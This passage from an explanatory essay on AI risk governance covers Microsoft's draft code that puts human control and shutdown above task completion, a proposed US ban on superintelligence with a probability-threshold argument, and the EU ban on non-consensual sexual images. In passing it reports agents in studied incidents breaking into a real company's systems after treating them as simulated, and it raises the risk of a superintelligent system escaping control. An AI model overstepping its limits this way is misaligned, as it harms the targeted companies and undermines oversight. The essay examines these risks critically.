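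### Failing a task to keep a rule

Some company rules come closer to avoiding harm directly. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), an article in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

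This puts safety above reliability, at least where the rules protect people. An agent that obeyed such a code would have abandoned an impossible cybersecurity exercise instead of breaking into a real company's systems, though its success rate would have been lower. Nobody would have needed to estimate the probability of a break-in to justify the rule.

However, failing a task can also hurt people. If the hospital's assistant may not propose a blood thinner before the day's test results arrive, and the laboratory's computers go down, a patient with a clot may die for lack of the drug. The assistant should obey the rule but alert a doctor, who can decide whether to make an exception, so such a rule works only if someone is available to take over.

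The rule also has to be a good one, and the model has to identify correctly when it applies. If a model's reasoning leads it to treat a real company's systems as simulated, as in the incidents that Anthropic studied, it might not apply a rule against attacking real companies. A hospital or a bank would therefore still want a barrier outside the model.

### Banning a hazard

The strictest way to avoid a harm is to ban its source. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban resembles inherently safe design, the measure that ISO/IEC rank first for reducing risk.

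Supporters can argue that risk management would not work for a superintelligent system. Nobody can estimate the probability that it would escape control, there would be no earlier accidents to learn from, and the first one might be irreversible. It is also unclear who would have the right to accept such a risk on behalf of everyone on Earth. A company's board would not, and it is doubtful that a single country's government would.

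But a ban gives up benefits, such as cures that a more capable system might find. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the ban, *L* the loss if it happens and *B* the benefit if it doesn't. If a ban would work perfectly, and forgoing the technology counts as zero, it is the better choice on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, the threshold is 1 per cent. Supporters of a ban must therefore still judge the probability, but only roughly. They need only think that the risk is above 1 per cent, whereas a company that wants to proceed under a strict limit may have to show that the risk is below one in a million. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that developers in other countries would ignore the ban, which weakens the case for a national ban.

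Definitions cause practical problems when lawmakers try to ban a type of AI. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) discusses one such proposal. If the traits that define a banned system are too broad, the law may cover useful systems that endanger nobody, but if they are too narrow, developers could avoid the ban by building systems that fall just outside the definition. According to the same article, Casar named a more limited ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to define, but AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so lawmakers would have to specify how much AI assistance to allow.

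The EU's new ban on sexual images made without consent needed a detailed definition even though the harm is familiar. The person must be identifiable and the image realistic, and cartoons, medical uses and minor edits such as better contrast are exempt. Systems intended to make such images are banned outright. A general image generator is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

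For general-purpose systems, even this ban includes a test of acceptable risk, which a provider meets partly by having a reliable filter. Lawmakers could have banned every generator capable of producing such images, but that would have removed many harmless products, so they accepted some remaining risk. Legislators who wanted to ban superintelligence would face the same choice for any system that might become dangerous but was not designed to be.
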